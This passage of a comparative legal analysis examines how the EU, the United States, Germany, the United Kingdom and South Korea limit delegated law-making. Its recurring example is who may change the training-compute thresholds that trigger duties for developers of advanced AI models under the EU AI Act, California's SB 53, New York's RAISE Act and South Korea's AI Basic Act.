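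To have an update suspended before the court rules on the case, a company must show a plausible case and a risk of serious harm that a later judgment could not repair, and the judge must weigh its interests against the public's. In September 2023 the General Court suspended Amazon's duty to publish information about advertisements, but the Vice-President of the Court of Justice overturned that order in March 2024. An AI provider would have similar difficulty, because extra testing costs money but seldom threatens a large company's survival.

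### What follows from annulment

An annulled act is treated as if it had never existed. If a court annulled a delegated act lowering the threshold to 5 × 10^24, the threshold would return to 10^25 without a new law. Annulment goes further than a vote by the Parliament or the Council to revoke the delegated power, because revocation leaves existing acts in force. The Commission would have to comply with the judgment, but could adopt a new act that avoided the error.

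Article 264 TFEU lets the court keep some effects of an annulled act. It did so with the sea-border rules, and with the DSA fees for up to twelve months after the judgments become final. If it annulled an increase in the threshold to 10^26, models between the old and new thresholds would suddenly be presumed to have high-impact capabilities again, so the court might give their providers time to prepare. It would have less reason to preserve an unlawfully lowered threshold, unless removing it would expose the public to a serious risk.

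Individual decisions do not automatically become invalid when the rule they are based on is struck down. In the 1980s the Commission fined a group of wood-pulp producers for fixing prices. Some sued, and the Court of Justice annulled most of their fines in 1993. Several Swedish producers that had paid without suing asked for their money back. The Court held in *AssiDomän* (C-310/97 P, 1999) that the Commission did not have to reconsider their fines, because the decision had become final for them.

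The same could happen to two AI providers fined for breaching duties that applied to them only because of an unlawful threshold. If only one contested its fine, that fine would be annulled. The other, having paid without a challenge, could ask the Commission to reconsider but would normally have no right to a refund. A provider therefore cannot safely rely on a competitor's lawsuit to undo an adverse decision against it.

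A successful plea of illegality has a narrower formal effect because the court disregards the rule only in that case, though in practice the Commission could hardly keep applying it to other companies. Compensation is unlikely by either route. In *Vreugdenhil* (C-282/90, 1992), the Court held that the division of powers between the institutions is not meant to protect individuals, so breaching it is not enough to make the EU pay damages.

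### Litigation over the AI Act

It is unclear whether anyone has brought a direct challenge to the AI Act, the Commission's guidelines or an AI Office decision, because the courts publish notices of new actions only some time after receiving them. In late 2024, a Bulgarian court referred questions about the Act's interpretation, but not its validity, in a dispute over a telephone company's automated billing (*Yettel Bulgaria*, C-806/24).

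The deadline for seeking annulment of the original Act expired in October 2024, and the deadline for the Digital Omnibus expired in October 2026. The guidelines are poorly suited to an annulment action because they are probably not binding, but a national court could still ask whether they are valid.

Enforcement has produced few obvious occasions for a lawsuit. Uuk reported that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their security practices. A company could perhaps contest a formal request backed by a fine, but that would not test the compute threshold. A provider would have a much better opportunity to ask the courts whether Article 51(3) is compatible with Article 290 if it challenged a designation or a decision rejecting its attempt to rebut the presumption.

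## Delegation limits in the United States

American laws on advanced AI also rely on training compute, usually with a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The US Constitution has no equivalent of Article 290 TFEU to settle who may change such a number. Article I gives "all legislative Powers" to Congress, and the Supreme Court has long inferred that Congress cannot delegate them, a rule known as the nondelegation doctrine.

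The Supreme Court has applied the nondelegation doctrine leniently. It has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935, according to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The doctrine reserves no particular subjects for the legislature, whereas the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of an area. American courts ask how much guidance Congress gave, and the Supreme Court has refused to make an exception even for taxes.

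### From Hampton to Gundy

In *J.W. Hampton* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a law that told the President to adjust import duties set by Congress where they did not equalise production costs at home and abroad. The President had raised the duty on barium dioxide from four to six cents a pound, and an importer objected that only Congress could do that. The Court reasoned that the law contained an "intelligible principle" for the President to follow.

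The Court found no such principle in two parts of a 1933 law meant to end the Depression. The part at issue in *Panama Refining* let the President ban shipments of certain oil but gave no criterion for deciding when. The part at issue in *Schechter Poultry* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for whole industries, with little guidance beyond the general aim of economic recovery.

*Whitman* (2001) shows that little guidance can be enough. The Supreme Court upheld a law telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set air quality standards at the level "requisite" to protect public health, which the Court read as neither lower nor higher than necessary. It added that Congress must give more guidance when it delegates more power. An agency needs very little guidance to define a "country elevator" (a type of grain store), but much more to set rules that affect the whole economy.

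By 2019 a stricter doctrine seemed likely. *Gundy* concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how sex-offender registration applied to people convicted before the law passed. The Court upheld the law by five votes to three, but the dissenters wanted a tougher test, and Justice Samuel Alito, who cast the deciding vote, said he would be willing to reconsider the existing test.

### The charge on phone bills

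In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a charge for which Congress had set no rate or maximum, so the expected revival of the nondelegation doctrine did not happen.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) subsidises phone and internet services for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecoms carriers pay for this and may pass the cost on to customers. Each quarter the FCC divides the programme's projected costs by the carriers' projected revenue. The result for the first quarter of 2022 was 25.2%, so a carrier expecting $10 million in revenue owed $2.52 million.

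Consumers' Research, an advocacy group, argued that Congress had to set a rate or a cap. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that a cap of $5 trillion would pass that test and limit nothing, while words can limit an agency tightly. Congress had told the FCC to raise a "sufficient" amount, which means no less and no more than is needed. The law also specified who should benefit and required that the services be essential, affordable and already in use by a substantial majority of households.

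The passage most relevant to AI rules is about obsolescence. The law describes universal service as an "evolving level" of service that the FCC must establish periodically. The challengers argued that this let the FCC redefine its own programme. The Court answered that the instruction to evolve was a direction from Congress, and that a promise of a landline in every home would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could fund new services because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. By the same reasoning, Congress could let an agency change a compute threshold if the law fixed what the threshold was meant to identify.

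Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, arguing that Congress had given away its power to tax. A post on Notice & Comment, a Yale Journal on Regulation blog, concluded that the Court's interest in a stronger nondelegation doctrine was fading, probably because it had found other ways to restrain agencies. *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), an article in the Cato Supreme Court Review, points out that no precedent stops the Court from striking down a statute in future. After this case, however, a challenger would need a statute that gives the agency much less guidance than the FCC's does.

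### Three limits that are easy to confuse

The intelligible principle test applies to Congress, and if a statute fails it, the agency loses the delegated power altogether. The other two restraints concern what a valid statute means, so a challenger can use them to defeat a particular rule without invalidating the statute.

Under the major questions doctrine, courts presume that Congress has not let an agency decide matters of great economic and political significance unless the statute clearly says so. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected an Obama-era plan that set emission limits on the assumption that power companies would move from coal to gas, wind and solar. The EPA could regulate power plants, but the Court found no clear authority for it to reshape how the country generates electricity. Venable (2026), a law firm, notes that the Court has still not settled what counts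 as significant enough, or whether the doctrine is a firm rule or just one aid to interpretation.

The tariff case added to that uncertainty. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that an emergency law letting the President "regulate" imports does not let him tax them. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). But the majority was divided on the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts and two other conservatives relied on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. According to The Regulatory Review, the doctrine now looks more tenuous.

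The split matters most for AI rules that rest on national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in the FCC case that the Court had never applied the doctrine in national security or foreign policy. Three Justices have since used it against emergency tariffs, which the President defended partly as a response to drug trafficking.

The remaining restraint comes from *Loper Bright* (2024). For forty years, under the *Chevron* decision, courts had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. *Loper Bright* ended that deference, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion to define a term or set a level, and courts then check that the agency stayed within that power and gave proper reasons. An agency that wants to change a threshold therefore needs an explicit power to do so, since it can no longer expect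 a court to accept a creative reading of an old law.

### Coal producers and racehorses

The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* describes a separate limit on delegation to private parties, which dates mainly from *Carter Coal* (1936). That case was about a law that let some coal producers set maximum hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests often conflicted with those of the companies they were regulating. Congress then passed a new law under which boards of coal companies only proposed prices, and a government agency could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that law in 1940.

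The FCC case followed the second precedent. A private non-profit company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the costs and adds up the revenue figures that determine the charge. The FCC appoints its board, approves its budget and can revise its estimates. Consumers' Research complained that the FCC almost never revised them. The Court held that this did not matter, because the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, even if it gave that approval readily. EU law seems stricter, since the scrap-metal scheme in *Meroni* failed even though the executive's observer had a veto. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted whether the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

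Lawsuits over horse-racing rules have tested how far the approval requirement goes. In 2020 Congress put a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of doping and track-safety rules, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC said it had no power to question the Authority's views. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022. Congress quickly gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and all three appeals courts that have considered the amended version accept it.

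They disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, search premises, issue subpoenas, impose fines and sue. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the Fifth Circuit that these powers are unconstitutional because the Authority can use them without the FTC's approval. The FTC can review a fine only after the Authority has searched, charged and punished, and an appeal does not automatically suspend the penalty. Duncan compares the Authority to a group of car enthusiasts who stop and ticket speeding drivers, and who would be enforcing the law even if the mayor could cancel the fines.

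The Sixth Circuit upheld the same provisions in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025), finding that the FTC also has the final say over enforcement. In its earlier ruling, the court had reasoned that the FTC could control the Authority's enforcement through rulemaking. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use a rule to change how a statute divides work.

The Fifth Circuit's argument is strongest on the Authority's power to sue, because the statute gives the FTC no role before or after the Authority does so. As of December 2025, the Authority had never used that power. Fines are a closer question because the FTC can reconsider them from scratch. *Off to the Races* (FBT Gibbons, July 2026) reported that the Fifth Circuit had put its ruling on hold and that the dispute was heading back to the Supreme Court.

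### Standards bodies and private auditors

Congress could safely ask a private standards body to recommend a capability test for AI models if the test took effect only if an agency adopted it and the agency could change it. Congress could also write a particular edition of a private standard into law, because it would be choosing the content itself. Referring to whatever edition is current would be riskier, as it is in the EU. If AI developers sat on the standards body's committees, their competitors could compare themselves to the smaller coal companies in *Carter Coal*.

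Auditors raise a similar problem only when they hold public power. An accountant who checks a company's books and reports to a regulator does not hold such power, and neither would an auditor who tests a model and sends the results to an agency. But if a statute let private auditors search a developer's offices, demand its model weights and impose fines, with government review only at the end, the Fifth Circuit would probably strike it down, while the Sixth Circuit might uphold it.

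Securities regulation is a safer model. FINRA, a private body, polices stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can investigate and enforce the rules itself, take away FINRA's role, and remove its directors for cause. The Fifth Circuit relied on these powers to distinguish FINRA from the racing authority, but did not rule on whether FINRA is constitutional. A law creating AI auditors could give the supervising agency the same powers and require auditors to get its approval before any search, fine or lawsuit.

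### Who can change the American thresholds

The first federal threshold came from President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. These were starting figures, and the order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly.

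That made it easy to change the number, and also to remove the whole scheme. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about industrial capacity for national defence that does not mention AI models. A challenger could have argued that the Act was never meant to support continuing supervision of AI developers, and after *Loper Bright* a court would have decided that without deferring to the government. No court ruled on the question, because President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

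State legislatures have made different choices:

| Measure | Main threshold | Who can change it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 operations | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and over $100 million in training costs | A state agency, for the compute figure from 2027 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Legislature | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
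| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Legislature | Signed in December 2025, to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

California's SB 1047 would have gone furthest in delegating the compute threshold. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the threshold every year, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The updates would have had to reflect technical developments and cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

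Under SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, only the legislature can change the law's definitions. The law requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about them and report serious safety incidents, with further duties for companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. This arrangement avoids any dispute about delegation but makes updates slower. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, is above the EU threshold but falls outside SB 53. If such models became dangerous, the department could only advise the legislature to act.

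New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on the basis of agreed amendments that bring it close to SB 53 and create an office for AI developers inside the state's financial regulator. Even if that office can make rules to carry out the law, that general power would not let it replace a number in the statute.

The federal nondelegation doctrine does not apply to state legislatures, but state constitutions impose similar limits. California's courts ask whether the legislature has settled the fundamental policy and provided adequate standards. New York's highest court was stricter in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), when it struck down indoor smoking rules because a health council had weighed public health against business costs on its own. This reasoning is close to the EU's test for essential elements. If New York let an official set the compute threshold, the law would need to specify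 how to balance safety against the burden on developers.

### Can Washington override the states?

Congress can preempt state AI laws, meaning override them by statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules.

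The order did not cancel SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a president cannot repeal state law. An agency's rule can override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The FCC's statutes concern communications by wire and radio, and do not seem to give it power over how companies test AI models. A court would interpret those statutes without deferring to the agency's reading, and might also require clear authorisation for a rule that displaced state law on such a prominent issue. The limits on delegation would therefore protect state thresholds from an agency, but not from Congress.

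### An invented federal clause

Suppose Congress passed this provision:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall by rule set the amount of training computation above which a developer must report a model and its safety tests. Until the first rule takes effect, the amount is 10^26 operations. The Secretary shall review the amount every year and revise it as requisite to identify models whose general capabilities match those of the most advanced models then available. The Secretary may seek advice from private testing organizations but shall make the final decision.

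The clause would very probably pass the intelligible principle test. It states the purpose of the threshold, and the Court in *Whitman* read "requisite" to mean neither higher nor lower than necessary. The yearly revision resembles the "evolving" service in the FCC case. If Congress attached a licensing requirement instead of a duty to report, it would need to give more guidance, because the Secretary would be deciding who could enter the market. A clause that allowed "any amount the Secretary considers appropriate", with no stated purpose, would be much closer to *Panama Refining*.

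Delegating to the Secretary also avoids an objection that Kavanaugh raised in the FCC case. He thinks broad delegations are much harder to justify when they go to independent agencies, whose heads the President cannot remove at will.

The major questions doctrine would not prevent the Secretary from raising the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26, since the clause expressly allows it. But the Secretary could not use the same clause to ban the release of models above the threshold. A power to require reports does not clearly include a power to prohibit releases, just as a power to regulate imports did not include a power to tax them.

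The clause does not define "training computation", and after *Loper Bright* a court would not defer to the Secretary's view of what the term covers. For example, a developer might use 9 × 10^25 operations for its main training run and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the developer would have to report only if both count as training computation. Congress could give the Secretary discretion over what to count by adding "as the Secretary defines by rule". The Secretary would still have to consult the public and explain the choice, and a court could reject a definition that had little to do with training.

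The last sentence of the clause protects it from the private nondelegation doctrine. A laboratory could recommend 2 × 10^26, and the Secretary could accept that figure unchanged. The clause would be much more vulnerable to challenge if it required reports on "any model that passes the latest edition" of the laboratory's test, because no official would then have decided which companies had to report.

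## Delegation limits in Germany, the United Kingdom and South Korea

The German and South Korean constitutions expressly limit the delegation of legislative power, whereas American courts infer a limit from a general grant of that power. Courts in both Germany and South Korea have struck down statutes for breaching these limits. The United Kingdom has no such limit. Parliament can give a minister almost any power, so a challenger has to contest how the minister used it.

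### Article 80 of the German Basic Law

German statutes often leave technical details to ordinances, which the federal government, a federal minister or the state governments can issue. Article 80(1) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires the statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of the power it delegates, and the ordinance to cite the provision that authorises it (English text in Constitute Project, *Germany 1949 (rev. 2014)*). The drafters of 1949 had in mind the Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

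Since 1951, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has required that a reader of the statute be able to foresee in which cases the government will use the delegated power, for what purposes, and roughly what the ordinances will contain. The Court reads the delegating provision together with the rest of the statute and the statute's history, so a short clause can be enough.

A second rule, which the Court developed mainly in the 1970s, requires parliament to decide essential matters itself, above all those that affect fundamental rights. It resembles the EU's test for essential elements. A statute that delegates an essential decision breaks this rule even if it defines the delegated power precisely.

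The Court can be strict about delegation in criminal law. A statute on beef labelling set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaches of EU labelling rules, but left a ministry to specify by ordinance which breaches were crimes. In 2016 the Court struck it down, partly under Article 80, because the statute did not make clear what conduct was punishable.

### The reactor at Kalkar

The leading German case on technical change concerned a fast breeder, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it uses, at Kalkar. In December 1972 the authorities issued a first partial construction permit, and the owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an operator could get a licence only if it took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The higher administrative court thought that parliament had to set more concrete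 criteria for such a dangerous technology, and referred the question to the Constitutional Court.

In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Atomic Energy Act. The court agreed that the decision to allow nuclear power was essential, and therefore one for parliament, because it had far-reaching effects on citizens' freedom and living conditions. But parliament had made that decision in the Act, which also covered fast breeder reactors. The amount of further detail a statute must contain depends on its subject and on how deeply it affects people.

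That left the complaint that the safety duty was too vague. The Court compared three phrases that German legislatures use to keep technical law up to date. A law on protecting AI model weights from theft could use any of them:

- **"Generally recognised technical rules."** An authority only has to find out what most practitioners accept, but the duty lags behind new technology. For model weights, it might cover the access controls that most security engineers already use.
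- **"State of the art."** A measure can count before practitioners generally recognise it, though authorities and courts find it harder to establish the facts. A new defence that had worked well in trials could become compulsory.
- **"Existing scientific knowledge and technology."** This is the strictest phrase. If science requires a precaution that is not yet technically possible, the authority must refuse the licence. A credible attack with no known defence could therefore keep a model off the market.

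The Court accepted the third phrase because a rigid standard could hold back both technical development and safety. It described the open wording as "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". But this wording leaves the authorities, and then the judges, to supply the content that the legislature left out. The Court also let the executive decide how much residual risk to accept, provided that an accident was as unlikely as possible, and less likely the worse its consequences would be.

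Parliament also had to monitor events, and the constitution could require it to reconsider its original policy if unforeseen developments called that policy into question. The question never became urgent at Kalkar because the government abandoned the finished reactor in 1991, before it had started up.

*Kalkar* strongly supports open-ended safety duties, but it gives weaker support for letting a minister choose a threshold, because the case involved no ordinance or numerical threshold. An authority applied a phrase in the statute to one plant, and a court could review the result.

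### Cage sizes and carbon budgets

German judges have examined numbers closely in other cases. In 1999 the Constitutional Court struck down an ordinance that allowed battery farms to give each laying hen 450 square centimetres of cage floor. The Animal Protection Act required farmers to house animals to suit their behaviour. The Court noted that a light hen at rest measures 47.6 by 14.5 centimetres, or about 690 square centimetres, so the hens in a cage could not all lie down at once. The minister could choose a figure, but this one contradicted the statute. The ordinance also failed to cite its full legal basis, which was enough to make it void.

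In the 2021 climate case, the Court found fault with the Climate Protection Act itself. The Act set yearly emission limits up to 2030 and required the government to set later ones by ordinance, with parliament's consent. The Court held that parliament had to choose the later limits itself or give the government more detailed criteria for choosing them, because the limits would determine how much freedom people had to do anything that causes emissions. In the Court's view, parliament's consent to an ordinance could not replace the public debate that comes with legislation.

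The government's side could cite *Kalkar*, since climate science also changes. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that writing details into a statute can harm fundamental rights where knowledge keeps developing. It held that this reasoning did not apply here, because the task was to bring about the change to a low-carbon economy and people needed to know the path in advance. Later that year parliament put new targets into the Act, including a 65% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030.

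A German ordinance setting a compute threshold would probably be lawful if the statute told the minister to identify models that match the most advanced ones. A judge could then compare the threshold with that aim, as in the hen case. If the statute let the minister choose any threshold that seemed appropriate, the climate case would be a much more worrying precedent. The statute would need less detail for a reporting duty than for a ban, because a reporting duty restricts developers less.

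### References to a changing private standard

Suppose a German statute required AI developers to follow a hypothetical "DIN standard 12345 as amended from time to time". One private committee would write the rule and could change it without a decision by parliament or a minister, whereas under the duty in *Kalkar*, authorities and courts had to work out what science required.

German lawyers object, as EU lawyers do, that the legislature would be approving editions of a standard that have not been written yet. They also make two arguments from the German constitution. Article 80 lists the bodies that can be given power to issue ordinances, and private associations are not among them. The constitution also requires laws and ordinances to be published, whereas companies usually have to buy a standard. A developer that checked the official gazette might not find out that its duties had changed.

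Germany's Constitutional Court has not banned all moving references, and they are easier to defend when the content of the text they refer to is narrow and predictable. But in 1983 it objected to reading a state law on former miners as tying their benefits to future collective agreements, because that would have subjected people with no say in those agreements to whatever employers and unions decided.

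German legislation therefore often refers to a specific edition of a standard or uses a presumption. The Energy Industry Act, for example, requires electrical installations to meet the generally recognised rules of technology, and presumes that an operator who follows the rules of VDE, the electrical engineers' association, meets this requirement. The operator can use another method, and an authority can rebut the presumption. This resembles the EU's system of harmonised standards, and critics call both binding in practice. Legally, though, the statutory duty does not change when the association publishes a new edition.

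### Ministers who can amend Acts of Parliament

In the United Kingdom, the courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can declare that an Act breaches human rights, but it stays in force until it is changed. Parliament could therefore pass an Act that sets a compute threshold and lets a minister replace the number "as the minister considers appropriate", with no stated purpose. That clause would be valid in Britain, whereas a German court might strike it down.

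Lawyers call a power to amend an Act by regulation a "Henry VIII power", after a 1539 statute that gave the king's proclamations the force of law. Modern Acts contain many such powers, often to update amounts and lists. Parliament relies on its own procedures to control them, and uses two main ones:

- **Negative procedure.** The minister makes the regulation, and it stays in force unless either House votes to annul it, normally within 40 days.
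- **Affirmative procedure.** Both Houses have to approve the regulation, usually before it takes effect. Acts commonly require this for Henry VIII powers.

Either way, Parliament normally cannot amend the text, just as the EU legislature cannot amend a delegated act. Parliament rarely rejects regulations, and the House of Commons last annulled one in 1979, on the price of paraffin.

Parliamentary committees do much of the scrutiny of delegated powers in the United Kingdom. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee of the House of Lords examines bills before they pass and asks whether each power is justified and subject to the right procedure. In 2024 it criticised the Product Regulation and Metrology Bill as "skeleton" legislation that left nearly all the substance to ministers. The government kept the basic design but agreed to consult before making regulations and to use the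 affirmative procedure more often. After an Act passes, a joint committee of both Houses checks whether regulations made under it exceed the powers it grants. That committee objects if a regulation incorporates future editions of an outside document without authority in the Act. The German concern about private standards therefore arises in the United Kingdom too, but Parliament can resolve it by authorising the practice in the Act.

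The committees can only advise. Their influence depends on governments wanting to avoid a defeat or delay in the Lords, and a government with a large majority can ignore them.

### How British courts read these powers

Judges can quash a regulation that goes beyond its Act, and they interpret Henry VIII powers narrowly. The leading case is *Public Law Project* (2016). A 2012 Act listed the kinds of legal case eligible for public funding and let the Lord Chancellor "vary or omit services" on the list. The Lord Chancellor drafted an order that would have excluded most people who had not lived lawfully in the UK for at least 12 months.

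The Supreme Court unanimously held that the order was unlawful. The power concerned kinds of service, but the order excluded a group of people whatever service they needed. If the wording had been unclear, the Court would have chosen the narrower meaning, because a minister who amends an Act does Parliament's work with much less scrutiny. The Court added that general words are not a safe basis for using a power in an unexpected way.

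A more recent case concerned a minister's power to define a statutory threshold. The Public Order Act lets the police impose conditions on protests that may cause "serious disruption", and lets the Home Secretary define that phrase by regulation. In 2023 the Home Secretary defined it to include anything "more than minor". The Lords had rejected the same change in a bill a few months earlier, but both Houses approved the regulation. The High Court quashed it in 2024, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2025, because a power to define "serious" did not allow a minister to give the word a meaning it cannot have. Likewise, a minister with power to define "highly capable" AI models by their compute probably could not set the threshold so low that it covered every chatbot.

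British judges are more cautious about intervening when a minister has stayed within the wording of the law and followed the required steps. The Online Safety Act lets a minister set the conditions that put a website in the most heavily regulated category. A site falls into this category if it uses a system that recommends content and has more than 34 million monthly UK users, or more than 7 million if it also lets users forward or share content. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged these conditions, arguing that they could cover Wikipedia even though it is quite unlike a social network. The High Court dismissed the challenge in August 2025 without considering whether other numbers would have been better.

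Parliament can also reverse a government defeat in court. On 27 January 2010 the Supreme Court quashed orders freezing the assets of terrorism suspects, because ministers had made them under a general power in an Act of 1946. Two weeks later, an emergency Act temporarily restored them. A British court can therefore make the government ask Parliament openly for a power, but it cannot stop Parliament from granting it. Since the UK has no general AI statute, nobody has yet tested these rules on a compute threshold.

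### Specific delegation in South Korea

South Korea's constitution is closer to Germany's. Article 75 allows presidential decrees on matters that an Act delegates "with the scope specifically defined". The Constitutional Court asks whether a reader could predict the outline of the decree from the Act as a whole. It requires more detail for taxes, crimes and other serious burdens, and less where the facts are varied or change quickly.

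The Court also reserves essential matters for the National Assembly. In 1999 it considered the television licence fee, then 2,500 won a month. The law let the public broadcaster, KBS, set the amount with a minister's approval. The Court held that the amount was essential because nearly every household had to pay it, so the Assembly had to set it or at least take part in setting it. The Assembly now approves the fee.

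In August 2024, South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled on climate targets in much the same way as the German judges. The law required emissions to fall by at least 35% from 2018 levels by 2030, and a decree set the actual target at 40%. The Court left that target in place but held that the law was incomplete because it had no figures for 2031 to 2049. The 2030 target shows one way to delegate a number, in which the National Assembly fixed the minimum and the government chose a figure above it.

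South Korea's National Assembly has little control over a decree once the government has made it. A committee can tell the government that a decree does not match the Act, but it cannot annul the decree. In 2015 the Assembly passed a law that would have strengthened this power, but President Park Geun-hye vetoed it.

### A compute threshold by presidential decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also known as the AI Framework Act, has applied since 22 January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose cumulative training compute is "equal to or greater than the standard prescribed by Presidential Decree". Unlike the EU's AI Act, the Korean Act contains no starting figure. Companies must identify, assess and reduce the risks of the covered systems, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) provides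 the translation quoted here, taken from a national research institute's database.

Article 24 of the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure that California and New York chose. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* also gives this figure. A system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Digital Today reported that all three conditions must be met. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example is well below the 10^26 threshold.

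When Park wrote, no Korean model had reached 10^26 operations, and only a few American ones probably had. Park cites estimates of 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5.

The government made the decree quickly. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) shows that a public consultation ran from 12 November to 22 December 2025. The President signed the decree on 21 January 2026, and it applied the next day. The government approved a revised version in July. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) describes changes on matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups, but none on compute.

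Article 32 could be challenged because a reader can predict that the decree will cover systems trained with a lot of compute, but not whether the threshold will be 10^24 or 10^27. The article does not refer to the most advanced models, nor does it set a minimum, as the climate law did. The delegation would probably survive, because the Constitutional Court accepts less detail on technical subjects that change fast, and the article states the purpose of ensuring safety. The burden is also modest, since fines under the Act cannot exceed 30 million won, about $20,000. Adding a sentence on which systems the threshold should identify would make the delegation much less vulnerable to challenge.

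Article 32 calls for the decree to set a compute standard, but the decree also adds two conditions, on technology and risk. Under the draft, the minister would have set these additional criteria in a separate notice, according to Chambers and Partners' *Korea releases draft enforcement decree of the AI Framework Act*. Moving them into the decree removed one step of sub-delegation but did not settle whether the Act allows them. A company is unlikely to complain, because these conditions can only reduce the number of systems the rules cover.

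For "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of the EU's high-risk category, the Act lists ten areas, such as medical devices, hiring and loans. It also lets a decree add other areas with a significant impact on life, physical safety or basic rights, according to the translation in CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). This delegated power is broader in one respect than the European Commission's, which does not include adding new areas.

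Park mainly criticises the ministry for changing the Korean Act's logic without amending it. If a company buys AI software to screen job applicants, the EU's Act gives that company duties towards the applicants. The Korean ministry's guidelines instead treat the company as a "user" whom the software's developer must protect, so most of the duties do not protect the applicants. The Korean Act is partly to blame, because it defines users as those who receive AI products or services. A rule about specific delegation does little to prevent such a change, because the ministry made it largely by interpreting a definition. The presidential council on AI strategy has since told the ministry to work on amendments.

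Nobody has much reason to sue yet, because the ministry is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in serious cases such as loss of life.

### The same threshold in three countries

The table assumes that a statute lets the executive set the amount of training compute above which developers must report safety tests. The Korean entry describes the actual law, and the German and UK entries are predictions.

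| | Germany | United Kingdom | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | The statute must fix the power's content, purpose and scope, and parliament must decide essential matters | No limit on what an Act can delegate; a regulation must stay within the Act | The Act must define the scope specifically, so that readers can predict the outline of the decree |
| Who enforces it | The Constitutional Court for statutes; other courts can also refuse to apply an unlawful ordinance | Parliament and its committees; courts for regulations | The Constitutional Court for Acts; ordinary courts, and finally the Supreme Court, for decrees that matter to a case |
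| How often it defeats a measure | Occasionally, as in 2016 and 2021 | Never an Act; courts sometimes quash regulations, and Parliament very rarely rejects them | Fairly often for tax and criminal laws, less so for technical rules |
| Compute threshold set by the executive | Probably valid if the statute says which models the number should identify; doubtful if it leaves the aim open | Valid even without a stated aim, but a court could quash a number that does not fit the Act's wording | Article 32 is probably valid, though it gives little guidance on how high the number should be |
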